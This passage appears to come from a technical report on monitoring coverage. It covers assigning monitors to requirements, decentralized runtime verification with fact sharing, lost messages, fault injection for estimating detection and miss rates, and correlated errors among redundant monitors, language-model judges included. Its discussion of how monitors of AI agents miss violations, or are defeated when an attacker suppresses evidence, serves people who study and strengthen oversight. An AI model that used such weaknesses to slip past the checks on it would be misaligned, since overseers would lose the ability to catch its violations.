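Hall's theorem states that a full assignment is possible if and only if every group of requirements passes a capacity test: the monitors qualified for at least one requirement in the group must have a total capacity no smaller than the number of requirements in it. When an assignment falls short, the algorithm can identify a group that fails this test, so the operators know which kind of monitor they need more of.

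In the invented team, the redundantly covered requirements have ten more assignments than single coverage requires. If some of the monitors assigned to them are also qualified for the two unassigned requirements, moving two of the extra assignments there raises coverage from 12 to 14 of 20 requirements, or 70 per cent, but reduces redundancy elsewhere.

Monitors that depend on one another's results must also be able to communicate. El-Hokayem and Falcone give an example with three monitors and four system components, in which two of the monitors have fixed places. On one of the components, the third monitor could not send its results to a monitor that needs them, because no path connects their components in that direction, but another placement works. Their procedure searches for placements that respect such paths. This is relevant to split requirements, because having enough monitors doesn't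 help if they can't exchange data.

### The smallest sufficient team

Before buying any monitors, an organisation might want to find the smallest team that covers every requirement. Amornbunchornvej leaves to future work a version of this problem that is harder because the team must also plan and carry out the project. The verification part alone is the well-known set cover problem. Each candidate monitor has a set of requirements it is qualified for, and the aim is to choose as few monitors as possible while including every requirement in at least one chosen set.

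Set cover is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. *Monitoring the edges of a graph using distances* (2020) translates set cover into the problem of placing monitors in a network so that they watch every link. Placing the monitors is therefore NP-hard too, since a fast exact method for it would also solve set cover quickly. A computer can still solve small cases by trying every possible team, of which there are about a million with 20 candidate monitors.

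For larger cases there is a simple greedy method: keep adding the monitor that covers the most requirements still uncovered. It doesn't always find the smallest team. Suppose there are six requirements and three candidates:

| Monitor | Qualified for requirements |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

The greedy method starts with C, which covers four requirements. It then adds A to cover requirement 3 and B to cover requirement 6, so it selects three monitors, although A and B are enough.

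If no monitor is qualified for more than s requirements, the greedy team is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/s times as large as the smallest team. This bound is 2.45 for s = 6 and about 3.6 for s = 20, and it grows roughly like the natural logarithm of s. No fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better ratio for set cover in general unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

We can often show that a team is as small as possible. *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels* (2023) considers sets of components in which no two can be monitored from the same place. Each component in such a set needs its own sensor, so the number of sensors must be at least the size of the set. In the example above, no monitor is qualified for both requirement 3 and requirement 6. Any sufficient team therefore has at least two members, so no sufficient team is smaller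 than the team of A and B.

The greedy guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a monitor never adds more to a large team than it would have added to a small one. Pooled coverage doesn't have this property. In the smart home, one monitor covers none of the 6 requirements, two cover 2, and three cover all 6, so a method that looks only one monitor ahead finds no gain from adding the first. Thakore and colleagues, whose ratio pools indicators, treat deployment as an optimisation problem that balances detection against cost. They report finding the best deployment within minutes for systems with hundreds of monitors and attacks, so the theoretical difficulty need not prevent practical use.

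### Covering each requirement more than once

A requirement has r-fold coverage if at least r qualified monitors are assigned to check it. In the invented team, 12 of the 20 requirements (60 per cent) have at least one-fold coverage and five (25 per cent) have at least two-fold coverage. The same five have three-fold coverage, and none has more. A requirement with r-fold coverage still has a working monitor after any r − 1 monitors fail. These percentages are more informative than the average of 1.1 assignments per requirement because they show how unevenly the assignments are spread.

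Thakore and colleagues measure redundancy differently, because in their model one detection may require several monitors. For each set of indicators sufficient for detection, they count the monitors that can supply each indicator and take the smallest count. They then add these smallest counts over all the sufficient sets.

Suppose the team must detect a gas valve that is open while the tenants sleep. One sufficient set of indicators is "valve open", from the kitchen camera, and "asleep", from the motion sensors. Each indicator has one source, so the redundancy is 1. A second kitchen camera doesn't raise it, because "asleep" still has only one source. If a gas meter is added and "gas flowing" with "asleep" is also sufficient, the redundancy becomes 1 + 1 = 2. But both sets need the motion sensors, so the team can't detect the event if these fail. A redundancy of 2 on this measure therefore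 doesn't guarantee, as two-fold coverage would, that the team can lose any one monitor and still detect the event.

That guarantee assumes that monitors fail separately. Thakore and colleagues note that an attacker can also target the monitors, and they draw a graph of what each monitor depends on. If an attacker takes over a machine, that machine's log of remote logins can no longer be trusted. In the invented team, suppose the same three monitors check all five redundantly covered requirements and all three run on one computer. Those requirements then all depend on that computer, and if it fails, coverage drops to 7 of 20, or 35 per cent.

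Monitors can also work perfectly and still miss the same violations because they use similar methods. In chip testing, the number of times a set of tests detects a fault affects how many real defects it catches. Pomeranz and Reddy, in *Definitions of the Numbers of Detections of Target Faults*, criticise an earlier way of counting that treats two tests as separate detections even if they differ only in inputs unrelated to the fault. Similarly, it is better to count two monitors that apply the same rule to the same log as one, unless there is evidence that one can catch what the other misses.

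### How many agents to watch for a disagreement

For some requirements, a team can save effort by watching fewer agents. Kaminka (2008), in *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams*, studies one such requirement, that all members of a team must be following the same plan, or whatever else they have agreed on. An observer sees what an agent does and infers which plans, possibly several, would explain it.

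Kaminka calls an agent a key agent for a pair of plans only if an observer can tell which of the two it is carrying out. Suppose a team of warehouse robots must all be loading or all be unloading. A robot with a lamp that is green during loading and red during unloading is a key agent for those two plans. Any agent can become a key agent by broadcasting its plan.

When the evidence is ambiguous, the observer needs a policy for choosing an explanation. Choosing the one with the fewest different plans never produces a false alarm but may miss a disagreement, while choosing the one with the most different plans catches every disagreement but may raise false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe showed earlier that a central observer who watches everybody can use these policies to avoid either kind of error, but no such policy guarantees avoiding both.

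Kaminka proves that a central observer who belongs to the team and avoids false alarms can watch only the key agents and still detect every disagreement it would have detected by watching everybody. It may miss some disagreements either way.

If the agents watch one another, they can avoid both kinds of error, provided that there is a key agent for every pair of plans. For each pair that includes its own plan, an agent that is not a key agent for the pair has to watch one that is. All the key agents for the same pair must also watch each other. Previously, every agent had to watch all the key agents. For 100 agents, two plans and five key agents, the savings work out as follows:

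| Who watches whom | Number of watching links |
|---|---|
| Every agent watches every other agent | 9,900 |
| Every agent watches every key agent | 495 |
| The 95 others watch one key agent each, and the key agents watch each other | 115 |
| The links only just connect the whole team | 99 |

Every arrangement needs at least 99 links. With fewer, the team splits into groups that have no contact, and one group can change its plan without the others noticing. Kaminka conjectures, but has not proved, that a connected arrangement close to this minimum is enough, with each key agent linked to just one other.

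The proven condition is hard to meet in practice. Kaminka reconstructed who could see whom in thousands of situations from RoboCup, a football competition for robots and simulated players. Without communication, the condition held for only about 5 per cent of a game, because a player typically sees two or three key agents. If the conjecture is true, detection would be guaranteed in over 70 per cent of the situations.

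These results also assume that everyone who watches an agent draws the same conclusions about it, which may not be true of monitors with different views. For example, a camera that can't distinguish colours would get no information from the robot's lamp. Before applying these limits to such a team, one would have to check that each key agent is unambiguous to the monitors assigned to watch it.

### Dividing the work during a run

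A traceability matrix fixes in advance which monitor covers which requirement. Kupferman and Shenwald (2025) show in *Coverage Games* that fixing such a division in advance can be a restriction. In their games, one player controls several agents and has a list of objectives. The player wins if each objective is achieved by at least one agent, whatever an opponent does. The agents act on the world, for example by repeatedly patrolling certain places, and don't monitor requirements.

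If there are at least as many agents as objectives, each objective can have its own agent. With fewer agents, the best division may depend on what the opponent does. In one example, two agents must between them keep visiting red, green and yellow places forever. They start by going round all three colours together. At any point, the opponent may send them both to one of two junctions:

| Junction | One agent can keep visiting | The other can keep visiting |
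|---|---|---|
| First | Red and green | Yellow |
| Second | Green and yellow | Red |

If the agents agree in advance that one will take red and green, they fail at the second junction, and if they agree that one will take green and yellow, they fail at the first. They can win only by waiting to see which junction they are at before they divide the colours.

This flexibility makes planning harder. If the player controls every move, deciding whether the agents can cover all the objectives is NP-complete. Kupferman and Shenwald prove hardness by a reduction from vertex cover, a special case of set cover. With an opponent, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder. In some games neither side has a winning strategy, so proving that a team can't guarantee coverage doesn't prove that an opponent has one plan that would always defeat it.

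The games suggest, by analogy, that a fixed matrix can understate what a team of monitors could do. Suppose a human reviewer is qualified for two requirements but can handle only one at a time. One requirement applies only by day and the other only by night. A matrix that allows the reviewer one row leaves the other requirement unassigned, even though the reviewer could cover both by switching at dusk. To count both as covered, the team would need a rule for when the reviewer switches and would have to show that the two requirements never need attention at the same time.

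## Simulations: monitors that exchange observations

Pooled coverage assumes that monitors can freely share everything they see. Catta and colleagues simulated the smart home with monitors that can exchange only individual facts, within a budget. Their results give some idea of how many split requirements a real team could recover, and how much its monitors would have to exchange to do so.

### Treating unseen facts as false

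At each step, an ordinary three-valued monitor reads a list of the facts that hold and treats any fact missing from the list as false. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) point out in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* that this works only if the monitor sees everything. One of their rules for a simulated rover in a nuclear plant is that it never returns to base for decontamination when there is no gamma radiation. If the radiation sensor fails, the radiation is missing from the list, so the monitor reports a violation when the rover correctly turns back.

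Their remedy is to replace each fact with two labels, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If neither label appears at a step, the monitor doesn't know whether the fact held. This leads to six verdicts, depending on which outcomes are still possible:

| Verdict | Outcomes still possible for this monitor |
|---|---|
| True | Met |
| False | Broken |
| Undefined | Undefined |
| "?, not false" | Met or undefined |
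| "?, not true" | Broken or undefined |
| "?" | Met, broken or undefined |

"Undefined" means the monitor lacks information it needs to reach a verdict. Suppose M2 observes at the first step that nobody is at home. R4 requires the tenants to be at home until the washing machine runs, so the verdict depends on whether the machine was already running. M2 can't observe this, and no later observation will reveal it, so M2 returns "undefined".

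### How the monitors trade facts

Six-valued monitors recognise that they lack information but do nothing to get it. Catta and colleagues add a trading procedure, which divides the run into time windows of a fixed number of steps and repeats the following for each window:

1. Each monitor lists the facts that it needs and can't see. It requests as many as its share of the budget allows, at a cost of 1 per fact.
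2. A central program, the orchestrator, checks whether a series of trades can satisfy all the requests within the total budget. Facts move only in pairs, so a monitor that sends a fact to another must get one back from it.
3. If no such series exists, the monitors share nothing and try other requests until they run out of options.
4. If one exists, the orchestrator instructs each monitor which facts to send. The monitors send them directly to one another.
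5. Each monitor adds the facts it received to its own observations and updates its verdict. It stops once the verdict is true, false or undefined.

In the smart home, the monitors' needs match exactly:

| Monitors | First monitor sends | Second monitor sends |
|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 | Coffee machine on (for R3) | Tenants asleep (for R1) |
| M1 and M3 | Oven on, coffee machine on (for R5) | Daytime, washing machine running (for R2) |
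| M2 and M3 | Tenants asleep (for R6) | Washing machine running (for R4) |

A full exchange therefore moves eight facts in four trades. If one takes place in every window, each monitor becomes qualified for both its requirements, and individual coverage rises from 0 of 6 to 6 of 6. The procedure doesn't guarantee a full exchange in every window. If M1 doesn't learn in one window that the tenants are asleep, it can miss a violation of R1 that a later exchange won't reveal.

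A budget of eight is also too small for a full exchange in one window. The procedure divides the budget equally among the three monitors, and M1 and M3 each need three facts, so the budget must be at least nine.

Longer windows reduce the number of negotiations but delay verdicts, because a monitor reads the whole window before it updates its verdict. With windows of 100 steps, a violation at the first step goes unreported for at least another 99 steps.

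### One run with three kinds of monitor

Catta and colleagues compared the three kinds of monitor on three short runs. One is the four-step run described earlier, in which the oven and the washing machine run together in daylight at the last step:

| Requirement | Three-valued monitor | Six-valued monitor | Six-valued monitor with sharing | Verdict with a complete view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | ? | ? | ? | ? |
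| R2 | ? | ?, not true | False | False |
| R3 | False | ?, not true | ? | ? |
| R4 | False | Undefined | False | False |
| R5 | False | False | False | False |
| R6 | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The three-valued monitors make two mistakes. M1 observes the oven but treats daylight and the washing machine as false, so it misses the violation of R2. M2 raises the false alarm about R3 described earlier. M2's verdict on R4 is right by luck. At the first step, the run lists the tenants as asleep but, oddly, doesn't list them as in the house, and M2 treats the washing machine as off without evidence.

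Without sharing, the six-valued monitors give no wrong verdict, but three of their six verdicts are less informative than they could be. With sharing, all six are correct. On this run, the trade between M1 and M3 benefits M1, which can now detect the violation of R2. Catta and colleagues credit the trade with M3's verdict on R5, but M3 had already reached that verdict alone.

The three runs give 18 verdicts for each kind of monitor. Comparing them with the complete runs gives these totals:

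| Monitor | Same as with a complete view | Less informative | Missed violation | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-valued | 11 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Six-valued | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Six-valued with sharing | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The six-valued monitors don't guess, so they match the complete view less often than the three-valued monitors, which sometimes guess right. The perfect score with sharing assumes that the budget covers every fact the monitors need. Catta and colleagues don't show how the score falls when the budget is too small.

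### Ten thousand random formulas

In a larger test, Catta and colleagues randomly generated 10,000 temporal-logic formulas, varying their size, operators and the amount of missing information. Monitors that shared facts returned a defined verdict for 9,020 formulas, compared with 5,760 for "standard" monitors. Undefined verdicts fell by 77 per cent, from 4,240 to 980.

This is evidence that sharing helps, but the 90 per cent does not measure coverage. The formulas were random, not taken from a real requirement set. "Defined" also seems to mean any verdict except "undefined", because the two categories add up to 10,000. If so, it includes "?", which leaves the requirement unsettled. By that standard, the six-valued monitors in the smart home return defined verdicts in 15 of 18 cases without sharing, although none of them is qualified for any requirement.

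The baseline is unclear as well. Three-valued monitors can't return "undefined", so the "standard" monitors were presumably six-valued monitors that didn't share.

Catta and colleagues don't report checking the 9,020 verdicts against complete runs, but they prove that the method is sound. If the monitors exchange accurate observations, any "true" or "false" verdict is the same one a monitor with a complete view would return. The method isn't complete, so it may fail to reach a verdict that a complete view would give. One reason may be its use of two labels. For example, "the coffee machine is on or off" is always true, but a monitor with neither label for the coffee machine can't confirm either half.

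The monitors also have to trust the orchestrator. It learns which facts they lack and what verdicts they reach, though it doesn't receive their observations. A faulty orchestrator could refuse every trade or instruct a monitor to reveal facts that no other monitor requested. If it crashed, the monitors would stop, because they wait for its replies.

### Delay and messages

El-Hokayem and Falcone simulated other ways to share the work and measured delay and network traffic, which Catta and colleagues did not measure. In orchestration, every component sends its observations to one main monitor. In migration, one monitor works at a time and passes the partly evaluated requirement to another that can supply a missing fact. In choreography, the monitors check separate parts of the requirement and send one another verdicts.

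The table gives averages for six components on one of the four sets of random runs. Data are in units based on the number of bytes.

| Method | Delay in rounds | Messages per round | Data per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.70 | 6.98 | 96 |
| Migration | 1.82 | 0.53 | 133 |
| Choreography | 2.59 | 5.80 | 52 |

Migration sends the fewest messages but the most data, because each message contains the history that is still unresolved. The amount of data varies widely, with a mean of 133 and a standard deviation of 313.

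Averages over random formulas can hide bad cases. El-Hokayem and Falcone also tested formal requirements for Chiron, a user-interface system, on runs of 279 events. Choreography's delay averaged 134 rounds for one requirement and 117 for another, because a simple rule for dividing the formulas had made the monitors depend on one another inefficiently. Orchestration had the lowest delays.

A team can also guarantee that it will eventually reach every verdict available to a central monitor. Cornebize and Falcone (2014), in *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages*, prove this for monitors that pass on all unresolved observations and share a clock. If every monitor may start a message and messages are as frequent as events, the delay in events is at most the number of components. In their tests with three components, the largest random formulas took these averages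 per run:

| Method | Messages | Total size in bits | Extra delay in events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central monitor | 91 | 272 | None |
| Monitors exchange observations and states | 116 | 1,180 | 1.66 |
| Monitors exchange rewritten formulas | 47 | 284,000 | 0.76 |

The third method halves the number of messages but sends about a thousand times as much data as the central monitor receives. A comparison based only on message counts would rank it as using the least communication.

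### When messages go missing

El-Hokayem, Cornebize and Falcone all assume that every message arrives. If messages can be blocked, a missing report is ambiguous. Suppose M1 observes an open gas valve and receives no report from M2 that the tenants are asleep. Either the tenants are awake, or somebody has blocked the report. M1 has the same information in both cases, so if it must answer by a deadline, either answer, "violation" or "no violation", could be wrong.

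*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that no monitor can avoid this problem if an attacker can suppress evidence and the requirement depends on events from at least two places. The monitor needs a third answer, "unknown".

A monitor can justify reporting no violation only if every component that could have supplied evidence sends at least one message per time window. One message is enough if it gives the number of the component's latest event and the time up to which its record is complete, because the monitor can then tell whether it has missed anything. In tests with a swarm of robots using plans from a language model, this approach never wrongly reported a run with missing evidence as free of violations, whereas a coordinator without these safeguards did so three times.

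In the smart home, this would mean at least three messages per window, even if nothing happened.

### Estimating what happened in a gap

A monitor that detects an event but can't identify it can assign probabilities to the possible events. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2022), in *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps*, apply this to agents that must follow a communication protocol. In their example, Alice first writes either to Bob, with probability 0.7, or to Dave, with probability 0.3. The monitors detect a message but can't identify it. Bob's monitor then observes him writing to Charlie. The protocol permits this only after Alice has written to Bob, and gives it a probability of 0.6. Bob's monitor infers that the unidentified message was Alice's to Bob, informs the other monitors, and assigns this history a probability of 0.7 × 0.6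 = 0.42.

The inference assumes that the agents are following the protocol. If Alice had in fact written to Dave, Bob's message would be a violation, and the monitors would miss it. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors may never discover such an error.

They use the resulting figures to estimate how likely it is that the system follows the protocol. But each additional event multiplies the figure by that event's probability, so the figure tends to fall as a run gets longer, even if the monitors see everything and nothing goes wrong. The figure is not a detection probability and does not justify counting a requirement as covered.

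Dividing the work does make the calculation much faster. In one of the larger simulated cases, a central monitor took 1,727 seconds to process 300 runs, while separate monitors took 2.89 seconds. But all the monitors must register each gap at the same time, which Ancona and colleagues call a serious limitation.

### The price of a split requirement

The smart home is the only one of these examples in which the communication needed for each split requirement can be worked out. R2 and R5 need two shared facts each and the other four need one each, for a total of eight facts across six requirements, or an average of 1.33. Sharing a fact means sending its value for every step in the window.

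Sending everything to M1 would take only six transmissions, because M1 already sees three of the nine facts. Trading takes more because three facts each go to two monitors. At least in this case, this weakens the argument that a central monitor adds network traffic. Trading monitors can still reduce traffic later by dropping facts they no longer need.

Reassigning requirements can reduce the number of facts the monitors need to exchange. M3 could check R2 if it had the oven's on/off state, which it already gets for R5. The monitors would then need only six facts. Under the pairing rule, however, M3 would still have to send M1 two facts in return for the two it receives, so the total would remain eight.

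For some requirements, monitors can share verdicts instead of facts. In *A Model for Collaborative Runtime Verification*, Testerink, Bulling and Dastani (2015) describe a car park where drivers must pay before leaving unless they have a disabled placard or a permit. One monitor checks windscreens and sends the exit monitor only "exempt" or "not exempt", without revealing who is disabled. Sharing verdicts doesn't work for the six smart-home requirements, because they depend on whether particular facts hold at the same step or in the right order.

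The test on 10,000 formulas doesn't show how much communication each requirement needs, because Catta and colleagues don't report how many facts the monitors exchanged. El-Hokayem and Falcone's averages for a single requirement range from about half a message to seven messages per round, but these are for different methods and random formulas. The average communication per requirement should be lower where many requirements use the same facts, since a monitor that receives a fact for one requirement can reuse it for the others.

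## Fault injection: whether monitors catch the violations they are assigned

Even a qualified monitor may raise no alarm when the system violates the requirement it is assigned to check. Its program may have a bug, it may crash or fall behind, or it may be a language model that overlooks a line in a log. A traceability matrix doesn't show these problems. Engineers look for them with fault injection, which means violating the requirement on purpose and checking whether the monitor reports it.

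### Detection probability

A monitor's detection probability for a requirement is the chance that it raises an alarm, given that the system has violated the requirement. The miss rate is one minus that probability. Huang's second telecoms monitor detected 22 of 30 breaches of the rule about ended contracts, so its observed miss rate for that rule was 27 per cent.

Bouricius, Carter and Schneider introduced a similar quantity in 1969 for self-repairing computers. Their "coverage factor" is the probability that the computer recovers, given that a fault has occurred. Recovery includes detecting the fault and switching to a spare part, so the coverage factor is usually lower than the detection probability.

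Suppose a part fails on 1 per cent of missions and has a spare that fails equally often and independently. If the computer always switches to the spare when the part fails, the mission fails only when both parts fail, which happens 0.01 per cent of the time. If the computer switches in only 90 per cent of those cases, the mission fails 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 per cent of the time, about eleven times as often. More spares would barely help, because most of the remaining risk comes from failures where the computer doesn't switch.

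Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for detection probability. If 2 per cent of an agent's outputs are wrong, a verifier that accepts everything is right 98 per cent of the time but detects none of the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the fraction of wrong outputs that a verifier accepts.

### Injecting violations and counting alarms

The basic estimate takes four steps:

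1. List the ways in which the system could violate the requirement.
2. Cause such violations without telling the monitor.
3. Confirm, independently of the monitor, that each one really broke the requirement.
4. Divide the number of alarms by the number of confirmed violations.

For agents that use tools, a program placed between the agent and its tools can do the second step. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes one that forwards each request to the real tool and can then alter the reply, for example by replacing characters or swapping words. It can also pass the reply on unchanged, which provides a control run with the program still in place.

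It is easy to forget to check whether an injected fault caused a violation. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scheduled 16,200 faults in messages between language-model agents, but 318 never reached their target. Of the 15,882 that did, the task failed in 80.2 per cent of cases. If the requirement is that the task succeeds, the other fifth of cases contain no violation, so a monitor that raises no alarm in them has not missed one.

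Arlat, Powell and colleagues developed fault injection into a statistical method in the 1990s. Their estimates weight each kind of fault by how often it occurs. Applied to violations of one requirement, the estimate is:

> Detection probability = p₁ × d₁/n₁ + p₂ × d₂/n₂ + …

Here p is the share of real violations that are of a given kind, n is the number of that kind injected, and d is the number detected. Suppose the smart home gets a monitor that receives both the kitchen and the motion data, so that it is qualified for R1. A test of this monitor might give these invented results:

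| Kind of violation | Share of real violations | Injected | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valve opens while the tenants sleep | 70% | 20 | 20 |
| The tenants fall asleep while the valve is open | 25% | 20 | 18 |
| The valve opens for under a second at night | 5% | 20 | 4 |

The monitor detected 42 of 60 injections, or 70 per cent. Weighting the detection rate for each kind of violation by that kind's share of real violations gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 93.5 per cent. If the shares of the first and third kinds were swapped, the same test results would give 41.5 per cent. The shares have to come from records of real violations. Until a new system has such records, the results for each kind are more useful than any average.

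### How many injections are enough

If engineers inject 50 violations and the monitor misses none, its miss rate could still be well above zero. A monitor with miss rate m detects 50 independent violations in a row with probability (1 − m)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8 per cent. A higher miss rate would have produced such a clean result less than one time in twenty, so 5.8 per cent is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. The same method gives the limits for other results:

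| Violations injected | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

With no misses, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of injections.

Each of these limits applies to one requirement. The invented team counted earlier covers 12 requirements. If each passes a test with 50 injections and no misses, the 5.8 per cent limit holds with 95 per cent confidence for any one of them, but not for all twelve together. With the usual correction for multiple tests, the limit for all twelve together is 10.4 per cent each. Showing a miss rate below 1 per cent for each requirement separately takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 injections, even if each requirement has only one monitor.

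The calculation also assumes that the 50 violations are independent draws from those that really occur. Fifty copies of the same violation don't meet this assumption, and a monitor that follows fixed rules will give the same verdict on every copy. Language models are less predictable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, gave one model the same records twice, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and its first choice of diagnosis differed in 48 per cent of cases. Repeating an injection therefore gives more information about a language-model monitor, but only about how it handles that one violation.

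### Whether injected violations resemble real ones

In the 1970s, software testers also used injection to estimate how many real bugs remained in a program. They planted known bugs and measured the share that testers found. If testers find 40 of 50 planted bugs and 20 real ones, they appear to find 80 per cent of bugs, so the program should have about 25 real bugs, five of them still hidden. The idea came from radar stations, which put artificial aircraft on operators' screens to keep them alert and measure their performance. The estimate fails if the planted bugs are easier to find than the real ones. A typical programming mistake is harder to imitate than an aircraft on a radar screen, where a fake can look exactly like a real one.

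Message faults raise the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the underlying network in 3,600 runs to see what would reach the agents. In 36.0 per cent of these runs, they recorded none of the symptoms they were tracking. A fixed delay sometimes made a message late and sometimes caused a timeout. Corrupting packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message, presumably because the network software discarded the damaged packets. A test that gives agents corrupted messages therefore has to represent some other cause, such as a bug in the agents' own software, and its weight can't be based on network error rates.

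Zhang and colleagues checked that each injected fault left the expected sign in the log, and fixed the injection mechanism where it hadn't. A fair test of monitors needs this check, because no monitor could detect a fault that left no sign. But real faults may leave no sign, so the injected faults may be unrepresentative, and the results apply only to faults that do leave one. One injected fault, a 15-second delay in a message between agents, remained hard to see because the receiving agent's working time varied so much. The measured difference from a normal run ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower.

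Fault injection cannot test kinds of violation that nobody has thought of, but the estimated detection rate can be given as a range that allows for them. If 10 per cent of real violations are of kinds missing from the test, the monitor may detect anywhere from none to all of them, so the 93.5 per cent estimate for the smart-home monitor becomes a range from 84 to 94 per cent. The 10 per cent is a guess, but stating it shows readers how much the estimate depends on the list of violations tested.

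### False alarms

A monitor that raises an alarm on every run detects every violation. Detection probability therefore needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of violation-free runs on which the monitor raises an alarm. Many monitors raise an alarm when a score they compute exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both figures, so both have to be measured at the same threshold.

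If violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce so many false alarms that people learn to ignore all alarms, including the real ones. Suppose the system violates a requirement on one run in 1,000, and the monitor detects 90 per cent of violations but also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the runs without one. In 100,000 runs, it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real.

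Measuring false alarms requires runs without a fault. Zhang and colleagues included 25, and the smallest language model in their test recognised only one of them as normal. That model was better than the larger ones at detecting an overfull context, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its naming that fault too often. A larger model recognised 24 of the 25 normal runs, but one error in 25 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 17.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

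### When two monitors miss the same violation

Assigning a second monitor to a requirement protects it if the first one crashes. How much this raises the detection probability depends on whether the two tend to miss the same violations. If an alarm from either monitor is enough, a violation escapes only when both miss it:

> P(both miss) = (miss rate of monitor 1) × (miss rate of monitor 2) + covariance of their misses

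The covariance is positive if each monitor is more likely to miss a violation that the other has missed, and zero if their misses are unrelated. For two language models that judge answers, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses the same quantity, which is the rate at which their errors coincide minus the product of their separate error rates.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of violations. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of violations. If tests show that both miss 5 per cent, the covariance of their misses is 0.04, and the pair misses five times as many violations as expected. Adding the second monitor has then raised the detection probability from 90 to 95 per cent, instead of the 99 per cent expected under independence.

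Two monitors can produce this result without influencing each other. Suppose 80 per cent of violations are so obvious that both monitors always catch them, and each monitor misses half of the other 20 per cent. Each then misses 10 per cent of all violations. Even if their misses among the harder violations are unrelated, both monitors will miss the same violation in a quarter of those cases, which is 5 per cent of all violations.

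To measure the overlap, engineers have to test both monitors on the same injected violations. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable test. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures. For two monitors that each miss 10 of 100 violations, that is one shared miss, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. Five shared misses would be 4.4 standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to be chance. The test treats all violations as equally difficult, so the excess could come entirely from some violations being harder for both monitors to catch. Knowing the cause may help engineers choose a remedy, but it doesn't change how many violations escape.

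The covariance can also be negative. If one monitor misses only brief violations and the other misses only long ones, together they detect every violation. A second monitor that is good at catching what the first one misses can therefore improve detection more than one with a lower overall miss rate.

With three or more monitors, measuring every pair isn't enough. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise correlations between models' errors don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, suppose three monitors each miss half of all violations, and both monitors in any pair miss the same quarter, as independence predicts. With these same figures, all three never miss the same violation if the number of monitors missing each one is always even, but all three miss a quarter of violations if that number is always odd.

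A second monitor also raises false alarms of its own. Two monitors that each have a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent have a combined rate of 9.75 per cent if their false alarms are independent and either monitor can raise an alarm. Requiring both monitors to agree would cut false alarms, but the pair would then miss every violation that either one misses.

### Programs written independently

Engineers once hoped that programs developed separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that the majority produce. If their failures were independent, the majority would rarely be wrong.

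In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write the same program without communicating with one another. From simulated radar data, the program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the main experiment, which ran all of them on a million random inputs. Several programs failed on the same input significantly more often than independence predicted. A few kinds of mistake caused most of these coincidences, chiefly in geometric calculations that the students had found hard even though they worked separately.

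*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with language-model agents in place of students. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 cases. In a run of a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures occurred where the specification was especially hard or ambiguous.

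Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if failures had been independent, a group of three would have averaged less than half a failure per million inputs, so redundancy helped far less than the textbook calculation suggests.

Nogueira and colleagues reached a similar result with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority votes of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the improvement that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, that percentage fell below 30. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

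These programs compute answers rather than watch other systems, but monitors that different people write from one requirement also share its ambiguities. If the wording of R4 disagrees with its formula, two monitors built from the formula will both miss violations of the wording that the formula allows.

### Correlated errors between language models

Language models used as monitors may also share mistakes because they have common training data, belong to the same model family, or had similar post-training (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). Using models from several companies removes only some of these causes.

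Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effective votes:

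> Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

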